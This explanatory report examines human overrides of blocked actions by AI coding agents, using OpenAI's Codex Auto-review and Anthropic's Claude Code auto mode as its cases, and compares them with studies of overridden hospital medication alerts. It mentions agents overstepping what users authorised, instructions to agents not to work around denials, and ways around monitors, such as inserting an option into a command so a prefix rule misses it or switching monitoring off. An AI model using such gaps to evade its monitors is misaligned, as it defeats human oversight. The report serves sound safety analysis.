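# Human overrides of blocked AI agent actions as a risk signal

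## How does a person come to override a block on an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands on a computer, change files, send messages or operate other software, usually to carry out a task that a person has described in ordinary language. A coding agent may take a one-line request from a software developer and work through hundreds of steps before it reports back. Most steps are harmless, but a few, such as wiping a database or publishing a password, could do irreversible damage. The companies that build agents therefore add checks after an agent proposes an action and before the action runs.

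One kind of check is a policy engine, software that allows or denies actions according to fixed, written rules. OpenAI, for instance, lets users of its coding agent Codex write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for any command starting with given words. Such rules are predictable, but they only match text. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` misses the same push when the agent puts an option between the two words. The other kind is a monitor, a second AI model or a simpler classifier that evaluates what a proposed action would do and can stop it. A monitor handles unusual wording better, but it makes mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

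A block occurs when a policy engine or monitor denies one proposed action before it runs. Nobody can lift a hard block from the prompt, but an approver, usually the developer who gave the agent its task, can override a soft block and let the action run. An override alone doesn't show whether the block was a mistake. The approver may have corrected a false alarm, or may have lifted a correct block because they were tired, rushed or persuaded. Telling these cases apart starts with understanding how the decision reaches a person.

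### One action, from proposal to override

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected a group by matching their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

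In a system with both kinds of check, the policy engine checks that command first. If a written rule allows the command, it runs at once, and if a rule forbids it, the block is final. If no rule applies, the command goes to the monitor, which compares its likely effect with what the user asked for. Here the monitor blocks the command because the deletion is irreversible and the request was vague.

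The agent is notified of the block before anyone else. The result of the failed command includes an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the denial. The agent might then delete only the local branches and finish the job, in which case the user may never think about the block. Or it might stop and ask whether the user really wants to delete the shared branches. The user may know something the monitor does not, such as that all of those branches are their own and long out of use. If the user answers yes, that is an override, and in this case a sensible one.

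### OpenAI's Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default lets the agent only read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. The agent needs permission for anything else, such as a network request. Until April 2026, users had to either answer each permission request themselves or switch to Full Access, which removes these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third option, in which a separate agent answers the permission requests.

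OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation as of late May 2026, describes the reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job than the main agent. The reviewer receives a compact transcript (the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their output) and the exact action awaiting permission, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up more information without changing anything, though it seldom does. OpenAI designed it to stop actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, broadly weakening security settings, and permanently destroying data.

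Each decision comes with a written rationale. After a denial, Codex passes that rationale to the main agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by indirect means. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. A circuit breaker aborts the current turn (the work that follows one user message) after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent denied on every sixth review would therefore never reach either limit, since any 50 consecutive reviews would include at most nine denials.

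A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` in the terminal version of Codex. This opens a list of up to ten recent denials from the conversation, and the user picks one. The approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The retry goes back through Auto-review with a marker from Codex showing that the user approved the action. The reviewer takes the marker into account but still follows its policy, and it can deny the action again if the policy does not let users override that class of denial.

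In Codex, a user's approval is evidence for the monitor, and presumably it is usually strong evidence, but it does not by itself make the action run. Anyone counting overrides from Codex records would need to count the approvals users gave separately from the approved actions that then ran.

OpenAI has since changed the labels. *权限*, its Chinese-language permissions guide from September 2026, lists "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" (still called Auto-review in the settings) and "Full access". Sending requests to the automatic reviewer does not change the sandbox's limits. The human user is the default reviewer, so someone has to choose the automatic one.

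### Anthropic's Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in at that point.

Claude Code checks actions in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* as of September 2026. Written rules come first and can allow an action, deny it, or require the user to be asked. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, except edits to a few protected locations. The remaining actions, mostly shell commands and network operations, go to the classifier.

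The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a single yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic tuned it to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the filter flags an action. It reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design; the current default is Sonnet 5.

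Anthropic's classifier receives less information than OpenAI's reviewer. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the output because hostile instructions tend to enter that way. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore lacks some relevant evidence. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. Some mistaken blocks will result, and the user, who can read everything on the screen, is well placed to correct them.

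The two products also differ in what the agent learns from a block. Codex gives the agent a written rationale, but in most Claude Code sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". With only that text, an agent that turns to its user can describe what it was trying to do but has to guess why the action was blocked. The user may know more, because the on-screen notice may name the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

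A person can then override the block in several ways. In one that Anthropic describes, the user presses `r` beside an action in a "Recently denied" list. Claude Code then sends the agent a message saying that it may retry, and the conversation resumes. Here too, the action runs only after the user has decided and the agent has tried again.

The user can also override a block by stating their intent in a message. In Claude Code, explicit intent overrides a soft block, but Anthropic requires the message to describe the action directly and specifically. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not. When a user intended a blocked one-off action, Anthropic recommends stating that intent in the next message and letting the agent try again. This kind of override involves no button, so a log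 that records only button presses would not include it.

Repeated blocks can also lead to an override. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 over a session, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and Anthropic's older system of asking the user returns, whereas Codex aborts the turn. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. If the user approves the action in the prompt, it runs and auto mode switches back on, which ends the interruptions. In automated runs with no one to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with the rest. An earlier design ended such runs.

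Users cannot override every block. In the classifier, rules under the heading `hard_deny` apply regardless of the user's wishes or any listed exceptions. The built-in rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an external destination. Anthropic says that to get such an action done, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Deny rules in the policy engine are stricter because they apply in every mode, so leaving auto mode does not bypass them. An organisation can set these rules centrally for all its staff. It can also set soft rules centrally, but a developer can defeat those by adding a personal exception.

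Both products also block actions when the monitor reaches no judgment. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not show that the action is unsafe. Claude Code denies an action when the classifier's answer is unusable, and leaves that denial out of the "Recently denied" list. These are blocks because the action did not run, but a person who gets the action done anyway has not disagreed with any assessment of it.

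### How few blocks reach a person

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

| Stage | Actions |
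|---|---:|
| Proposed by the agent | 10,000 |
| Reviewed at the sandbox boundary | 720 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Three interruptions is 240 times fewer, close to the "roughly 200x" reduction that OpenAI reports. OpenAI cautions in its post that the ratios depend on the kind of work and how tightly the sandbox is set, and the snapshot's seven denials are too few for fine comparisons. Still, at three in 10,000 actions, a team hoping to learn from overrides would need about 330,000 agent actions to collect 100 blocks that stopped the work and went to a person.

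The funnel also shows why the override rate needs a careful definition. Suppose the user says yes to two of the three questions. Those two overrides are 29 per cent of all seven blocks, but 67 per cent of the three the user was asked about. The second figure is more informative about the approver, who decided nothing in the other four cases, so this report usually uses "override rate" to mean overrides divided by the blocks that a person was shown and could override. This definition is still somewhat ambiguous, because the four denials that the agent worked past remain in Codex's list of recent denials, where the user could find and approve one.

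Blocks look much less rare when counted by session, because one session can include many actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier denied at least one action in about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions at the payroll software company Gusto since mid-May 2026.

### Approving, overriding and bypassing

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow an action, whether or not anything has judged the action risky. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user gets one before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Approving such a prompt is a normal part of the work and doesn't contradict anyone. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 requests would have produced a prompt, and the monitor also found 713 of them acceptable.

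An override requires an earlier block and a person who reverses it. By default, Anthropic's classifier protects the second condition by stopping the agent from sending keystrokes to the terminal pane where Claude Code is running, because those keystrokes would let the agent operate its own controls. A person who says yes on the same screen may be approving an action or overriding a block, depending on what came before. After Claude Code pauses auto mode, a prompt may concern an action the classifier just refused or one it never examined, and only a record linking the prompt to any earlier verdict can show which kind of action it was.

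A bypass gets the action done without an override. For example, a developer who reads that the agent may not run a command can copy it into another window and run it there. The agent's log then shows a block and no override, even though the command ran. Switching the monitor off is also a bypass. Codex allows this through Full Access, and Claude Code allows it through a mode named `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in that mode.

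Broad allow rules have much the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program. Claude Code suspends rules this broad while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it. A narrow rule, by contrast, can give the classifier a fact it lacked, such as that a certain storage location belongs to the company. Anthropic recommends adding this information when the same destination keeps getting blocked.

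The developers' most quoted figure is Anthropic's finding that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. This is not an override rate, because it describes approvals of mostly routine requests. Neither is the 99 per cent of requests that OpenAI's reviewer approves, because there the monitor approves the request, not the user. Trębacz and colleagues list "user overrides" among the things OpenAI monitors in production, along with approval rates and added delay, but they give no number for them. Anthropic's reports on auto mode don't give one either. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an override rate for a coding agent, though OpenAI at least seems to have the data to calculate one.

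## What can an override rate tell you, and what can it not?

An override rate reflects both the quality of the monitor's blocks and the quality of the approver's decisions, and the rate alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a company found that its developers had overridden 80 per cent of the blocks that reached them. The developers may be clicking through warnings, or most of the blocks may have been false alarms.

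### The arithmetic

Block precision, P, is the share of blocks that are correct, meaning that the action should not have run. Let h be the chance that an approver overrides a correct block, and b the chance that they override a mistaken one, which stopped an action that was harmless and wanted. Then:

override rate = P·h + (1 − P)·b

The term P·h covers harmful overrides, and the rest covers overrides that put a false alarm right. The harmful share of all overrides is therefore:

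harmful share = P·h ÷ [P·h + (1 − P)·b]

A perfect approver would override every mistaken block (b = 100 per cent) and no correct ones (h = 0), so their override rate would be 1 − P, the share of blocks that are mistaken. If nine blocks in ten are mistaken, the ideal override rate is 90 per cent.

P itself depends on the monitor and on the work. Let q be the base rate, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. Let m be the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses, and f the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Then:

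P = q(1 − m) ÷ [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]

This is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson (1999) applied to alarms for computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, just two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2 per cent would be. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because harmless events so heavily outnumber harmful ones.

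### An illustrative example

In this illustrative example, a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. It misses 17 per cent of harmful actions and blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, which are the first error rates that Anthropic published for Claude Code's auto mode. On average it correctly blocks 8.3 actions and mistakenly blocks about 40, so P, the share of blocks that are correct, is about 17 per cent.

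A careful approver overrides 5 per cent of correct blocks and 95 per cent of mistaken ones. A habitual approver, who says yes to nearly everything, overrides 85 per cent of correct blocks and 97 per cent of mistaken ones. Suppose the monitor's developer cuts mistaken blocks from 0.4 to 0.05 per cent of harmless actions and changes nothing else.

| Illustrative figures | Original monitor | Improved monitor |
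|---|---:|---:|
| Correct blocks | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Mistaken blocks | 40 | 5 |
| Block precision, P | 17% | 62% |
| Careful approver's override rate | 80% | 39% |
| Careful approver's harmful share | 1% | 8% |
| Habitual approver's override rate | 95% | 90% |
| Habitual approver's harmful share | 15% | 59% |

The careful approver's override rate halves although the person has not changed. The habitual approver's rate barely changes, because this person approves nearly everything regardless of what was blocked. The share of overrides that are harmful can also mislead. When the monitor improves, the careful approver's harmful share rises from 1 to 8 per cent because there are fewer harmless overrides, while the expected number of harmful overrides stays at 0.4 per 10,000 actions.

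It is harder to infer how careful an approver is from their override rate. Under the original monitor, an 80 per cent override rate fits the careful approver, who lifts only 5 per cent of correct blocks (h). Under the improved monitor, the same rate requires an h of about 70 per cent (69 if b is 97 per cent instead of 95). An auditor who didn't know which monitor was running could not tell from the rate alone whether an approver was vigilant or lifted most correct blocks.

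Even if P were known exactly, the override rate would not show how well an approver tells mistaken blocks from correct ones. Under the original monitor, a rate of 80 per cent also fits an approver who hardly distinguishes between them, overriding 80 per cent of mistaken blocks (b) and 77 per cent of correct ones (h). Because mistaken blocks outnumber correct ones by almost five to one here, an error of one percentage point in b shifts the estimate of h by almost five points.

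If P is known, an override rate above 1 − P means that the approver must have lifted some correct blocks. Under the original monitor, a rate of 95 per cent implies that h is at least 71 per cent, even if the approver lifted every mistaken block, but a rate of 80 per cent implies no minimum. To learn more, someone has to examine individual blocks, as hospital researchers do when they ask experts whether a doctor's override was justified.

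The example also assumes that h stays fixed when the monitor improves, which may not be true of real people. Axelsson expected a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with each request, and finds that safety peaks when the system sends the reviewer only some of the actions. That result comes from a model, not a study of human reviewers. If people do behave this way, removing false alarms would also lower h, and a falling override rate would reflect both a better monitor and a more attentive person.

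### How well anyone knows the error rates

Anthropic measured the 0.4 per cent figure on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The 17 per cent miss rate for overeager actions comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent, while trying to help, went beyond what its user had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent. The classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

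That uncertainty matters a great deal for safety but has very little effect on P, which would stay between 15 and 19 per cent in the example. The assumed base rate affects P much more. If one action in 10,000 were harmful instead of ten, P would be 2 per cent and the careful approver would override 93 per cent of blocks. If 100 were harmful, P would be 68 per cent and the approver would override 34 per cent.

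A good measurement of that base rate is hard to find. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring of tens of millions of coding trajectories produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate testing. This suggests that serious trouble is rare, but the monitor examined whole conversations afterwards, so the alerts don't give the share of harmful actions among those awaiting permission.

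Anthropic has since published lower miss rates. In its August 2026 tests, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warned against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real work. Alongside these results, it did not publish a new figure for blocked harmless actions, and P depends more on that figure than on the miss rate.

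Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections, in which hostile instructions hidden in outside material steer the agent. To measure friction, they tested the reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent of them. Some of the other 0.9 per cent may have been dangerous requests that users had approved without much scrutiny, so we can't assume that all of those denials were mistaken. If we treated a user's approval as proof that an action was safe, every override would count as evidence of a mistaken block, and h would be zero by definition.

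### The same monitor on different work

A monitor's error rates also change with what people ask agents to do. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode's classifier examined 160 actions, missing 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocking 32 per cent of the authorised ones.

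These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't dispute Anthropic's measurement. Their test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the examined actions were unauthorised. As a result, P was about 55 per cent, much higher than in the example above. Yet the monitor performed much worse on both kinds of error, so high block precision doesn't necessarily mean a good monitor.

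P also varied widely within the test. When the task was to cancel computing jobs, 15 of 21 blocks were correct, but when it was to restart services, only one of 14 was. The careful approver from the example would have overridden about 31 per cent of the blocks on job cancellations and 89 per cent of those on restarts. The counts are small, and the agent sometimes retried a blocked restart, which added to the mistaken blocks. Still, a team that moved from cancelling jobs to restarting services could see its override rate nearly triple even if its approvers were just as careful as before.

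In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The three products' monitors approved 54 to 93 per cent of actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 10 to 37 per cent of authorised ones. Only about a third of each monitor's blocks were correct. None of the monitors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so on these tasks a block gave the approver little or no evidence about whether the action was permitted.

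Many of the monitors' errors arose because the requests left out limits on what the agent could do. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added those limits to the requests and had the monitors judge the same actions again, misses fell to 8 to 26 per cent and blocks on authorised actions fell to 2 or 3 per cent.

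They then had the agents redo the tasks from the start with the limits stated, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The monitors still blocked about 6 per cent of authorised actions in Claude Code and 1 per cent in Codex. Since there was nothing harmful to block, P was zero, and a perfect approver would have overridden every block. Clearer instructions can therefore make the work safer while raising the override rate towards 100 per cent.

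Changing the monitor can be just as disruptive. Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 requests that reached the monitor's second, more careful stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Improvements can be equally abrupt. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, rewrote a monitor's rules to include examples and counterexamples. With one model, the share of 252 harmless actions that were interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent, while detection of rule violations rose from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent. Configuration also matters. Anthropic's classifier blocks routine work less often once an organisation has specified which destinations are trusted. Two teams using the same product may therefore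 have quite different values of P, and it would be hard to compare their override rates without knowing each monitor's version, rules and settings.

### Blocks that never reach a person

The P in the override formula describes only the blocks that an approver was asked about, so it can differ widely from developers' error rates, which describe everything the monitor reviewed. Many blocks never reach an approver because agents work past them on their own, as in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues.

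Even with the same monitor and approver, the effect on the override rate depends on which blocks drop out. The original monitor in the example made 8.3 correct and 40 mistaken blocks. If the agent works past 80 per cent of the mistaken blocks and 20 per cent of the correct ones, P among the remaining blocks rises to 45 per cent and the careful approver overrides 54 per cent of them. If the agent works past 80 per cent of the correct blocks and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones, P falls to 5 per cent and the careful approver overrides 91 per cent.

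Mistaken blocks may be more or less likely than correct ones to reach the user. When a harmless command is blocked, the agent can often use a harmless substitute without asking anyone. But if the user wants a particular risky operation, such as overwriting a branch's history, no substitute will do, so a mistaken block is likely to reach them. Correct blocks may not reach the user either, because a reckless shortcut often has a safer alternative. The published figures don't show which kind of block reaches users more often, because they don't separate correct from mistaken blocks among those that agents work past.

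Claude Code's fallback to manual approval after repeated blocks also distorts the override rate, because the resulting prompts come from atypical sessions. In these sessions, the agent may have repeatedly tried to do something the user would not want, or the monitor may have repeatedly blocked actions that were part of a legitimate task.

### When the rate is low

An override rate can be low because the monitor is precise or because the approver defers to a poor monitor. Under the original monitor, an approver who overrides 5 per cent of correct blocks and only 20 per cent of mistaken ones would have an override rate of 17 per cent. That might look like good discipline, but it would leave four out of five mistaken blocks in place. The direct effect would be lost work rather than a security breach.

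Research on government algorithms suggests that recommendations can shift decisions in this way. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions. The same could well apply to developers, who may find it easier to defend leaving a block in place than lifting it if the action later causes damage.

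People can also keep deferring to a tool after it changes. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined detention officers whose risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. Supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release. If a second person can reverse an override, a record of final outcomes will understate how often the first person disagreed with the tool.

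Other low override rates have little to do with the approver's judgment of the action. A user may see a block, decide the task isn't worth the trouble and give up, or may bypass the block. In the agent's log, either can look exactly like a user who read the block and agreed with it.

### Overrides as legitimate human control

There is a good case for treating many overrides as the system working properly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Users usually know what they have consented to better than any monitor does.

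When a monitor blocks an agent from deleting shared branches that the user knows to be their own, the block gives the user a chance to confirm the deletion, and the user does so by overriding it. Under the definitions used here, the block counts as mistaken because the action was harmless and wanted, but it would be odd to call it a fault in the monitor. A high rate of such overrides might be a nuisance without being a danger. This reasoning doesn't extend to a colleague's branches, because the user can't accept that loss on the colleague's behalf.

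Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A risk tool gave each case a score from 1 to 20, and for the highest-risk cases a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required that approval. The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice what the score did not reflect.

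Evidence from other settings is less encouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones.

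Part of the difference may come from what each person knows. The hotline workers could check a faulty score against other information about the same family, while a bail judge has to predict what a defendant will do. A developer facing a block can be in either position. They know what they asked for and usually which files are theirs, so an override based on that knowledge deserves some trust. They may know much less about what an unfamiliar command will do to a production database, so their approval in that case is weaker evidence that the block was mistaken.

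## What do overridden hospital alerts show?

Doctors have been overriding automated warnings about drug orders for more than two decades, and researchers have often checked patients' records to see whether the doctors were right. There is no comparable evidence for coding agents yet, so the hospital studies are the best source on how often overrides turn out to be right when someone checks them individually.

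### How a medication alert works

When a prescriber, usually a doctor or nurse practitioner, enters a drug order, software checks it against the patient's record. A medication alert appears if the software finds a possible problem, such as an allergy, another drug that interacts badly with the new one, or kidneys too weak to clear the usual dose.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the drug alert system at 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The system had about 5,000 rules on interacting drugs, sorted into three levels. Level 1 alerts, for life-threatening combinations, required the prescriber to stop one of the drugs before going on. Level 2 alerts, for combinations likely to cause serious injury, let the prescriber cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason from a short list, such as "Will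 monitor as recommended". Level 3 alerts appeared on the screen without interrupting the prescriber. On a coding agent, level 1 would be a hard block and level 2 a soft one.

According to AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US government's healthcare research agency, Clement McDonald argued in 1976 that many medical errors come from the limits of what a physician can process, and that a computer could take over the repetitive checking. A few hospitals built their own systems in the 1990s and 2000s. A 2009 law then gave US hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records, and a later stage of the incentive programme required checks for drug interactions and allergies. The systems log every order, alert and response, and the patient's chart shows what happened next. That is probably why hospitals have the longest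 detailed record of people overruling automated warnings.

### Override rates across 23 studies

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts. For 15 of the studies, it also lists the share of overrides that expert reviewers considered clinically justified, which ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent.

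| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are only rough. In one study in Poly and colleagues' detailed results, only 12 per cent of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, which is below the range they quote. They also list a 71 per cent override rate for an outpatient study, *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care*, but its abstract reports that clinicians accepted 67 per cent of its 5,182 interrupting alerts.

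Still, results do vary within a single type of alert, and data from one Boston hospital partly explain why. In 2009–2011, prescribers in its intensive care units overrode 74 per cent of kidney alerts, and reviewers considered 27 per cent of those overrides appropriate. In 2016–2017 the override rate was 97 per cent and appropriateness was 87.5 per cent. The rise in appropriateness probably had more to do with a change in the alerts than with better judgment by prescribers. Between the two periods, the hospital had replaced its own carefully tuned alert software with a commercial product, which added alerts on routine electrolytes such as potassium. Those alerts accounted for half of the kidney overrides, and the reviewers thought them clinically insignificant. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care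 Unit*, found far more alerts and higher override rates under the commercial product, but no harm in the 43 overridden interaction alerts that they checked.

The same units showed the opposite pattern for alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. Prescribers overrode only 2.3 per cent of these alerts, but reviewers considered just 14 per cent of the overrides appropriate. That second percentage is uncertain because there were only 21 overrides, but the arithmetic of override rates predicts this pattern for a precise alert.

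### A higher rate for the better alerts

Two studies are unusually easy to compare because both cover the same Harvard practices from 2009 to 2011. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 60.2 per cent of 24,849 level 2 interaction alerts, and that 68.2 per cent of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode 78.2 per cent of 4,120 kidney alerts, and that only 29.4 per cent of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate.

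The chart reviews found no good justification for most of the kidney overrides, which suggests that the kidney alerts were worth keeping. A manager who had only the override rates would probably conclude that these alerts were the worse ones and consider switching them off.

Neither sample represents the average prescriber, though. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and Cho and colleagues left out anyone who had received 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years. The studies also used different criteria to judge overrides. For interactions, an expert panel first screened the drug pairs and counted an override as inappropriate if the combination carried certain risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. For kidney alerts, reviewers checked the patient's notes, drug history and six months of laboratory results.

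An override can also be judged appropriate because the prescriber promises to take a precaution. In 121 of the appropriate interaction overrides, the prescriber said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but only 43 did, according to the charts. Of all 496 overrides in the sample, only 214 (43 per cent) were both appropriate on the first screen and supported by the chart. A developer who overrides a block on the understanding that they will check the backups first is making the same kind of promise.

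### Frequent and infrequent overriders

Cho and colleagues tested whether the people who override alerts most often also make the worst overrides, as would be expected if a high override rate were a sign of carelessness. They studied the 40 prescribers who had each received more than 20 kidney alerts. The 25 most frequent overriders overrode 95.0 per cent of their alerts, and the others overrode 78.9 per cent. Reviewers who did not know any individual's override rate considered 28.4 per cent of the frequent group's overrides appropriate, compared with 31.6 per cent of the other group's.

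A gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. With samples of 194 and 95 overrides, the true difference might be as much as 14 points in favour of the infrequent overriders or 8 points against them. A prescriber's override rate was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular override was justified.

A person's override rate was a better guide to how many inappropriate overrides they made. Taken at face value, the figures imply that frequent overriders made about 68 inappropriate and 27 appropriate overrides per 100 alerts, while the others made 54 and 25. About 14 of the frequent group's 16 extra overrides were therefore inappropriate. Even if both groups had the same appropriateness rate, about 11 of the 16 would have been inappropriate, because most overrides of these alerts were.

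Even the "infrequent" overriders overrode almost four alerts in five. Because nobody in the sample was very selective, the study can't show whether selective people choose better. Results for the diabetes drug metformin hint that they might, since 54 per cent of overrides by physicians in the infrequent group were appropriate, against 21 per cent in the frequent group. But the difference ran the other way for another common drug, and with this many subgroups, one striking result is weak evidence.

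### When almost every alert is wrong

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged each alert and the response to it, and found only 28 alerts (7.3 per cent) relevant to the patient. The share is probably higher among the hospital's alerts in general, because the researchers chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant.

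The department's computer log undercounted overrides. The alerts did not interrupt anyone, so the log showed only whether an order had changed. Physicians often removed an order after an alert and then entered it again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. The log had classed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden. After reading the records, the researchers counted 355 overrides in all, so at least 155 of those 182 alerts (85 per cent) had been overridden.

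An earlier study of the same hospital's alerts, which relied on the log, found an override rate of 61.9 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent in this study. The recount explains only part of the difference, because the hospital had also changed its alert database and the new sample favoured unpopular alerts. Even so, a log of immediate responses can badly understate how often people eventually override alerts.

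Because the reviewers assessed accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, the study also gives separate override rates for irrelevant and relevant alerts, which an overall rate conceals. Physicians overrode 340 of 354 irrelevant alerts (96 per cent) and 15 of 28 relevant ones (54 per cent). Of the 355 overrides, 340 (96 per cent) were justified, yet physicians overrode about half of the alerts that mattered. Most hospital studies sample only overrides, so they can measure how many overrides were justified but not how many relevant alerts were overridden.

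The 54 per cent figure is based on only 28 relevant alerts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 70 per cent. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the results are still too uncertain to rely on heavily.

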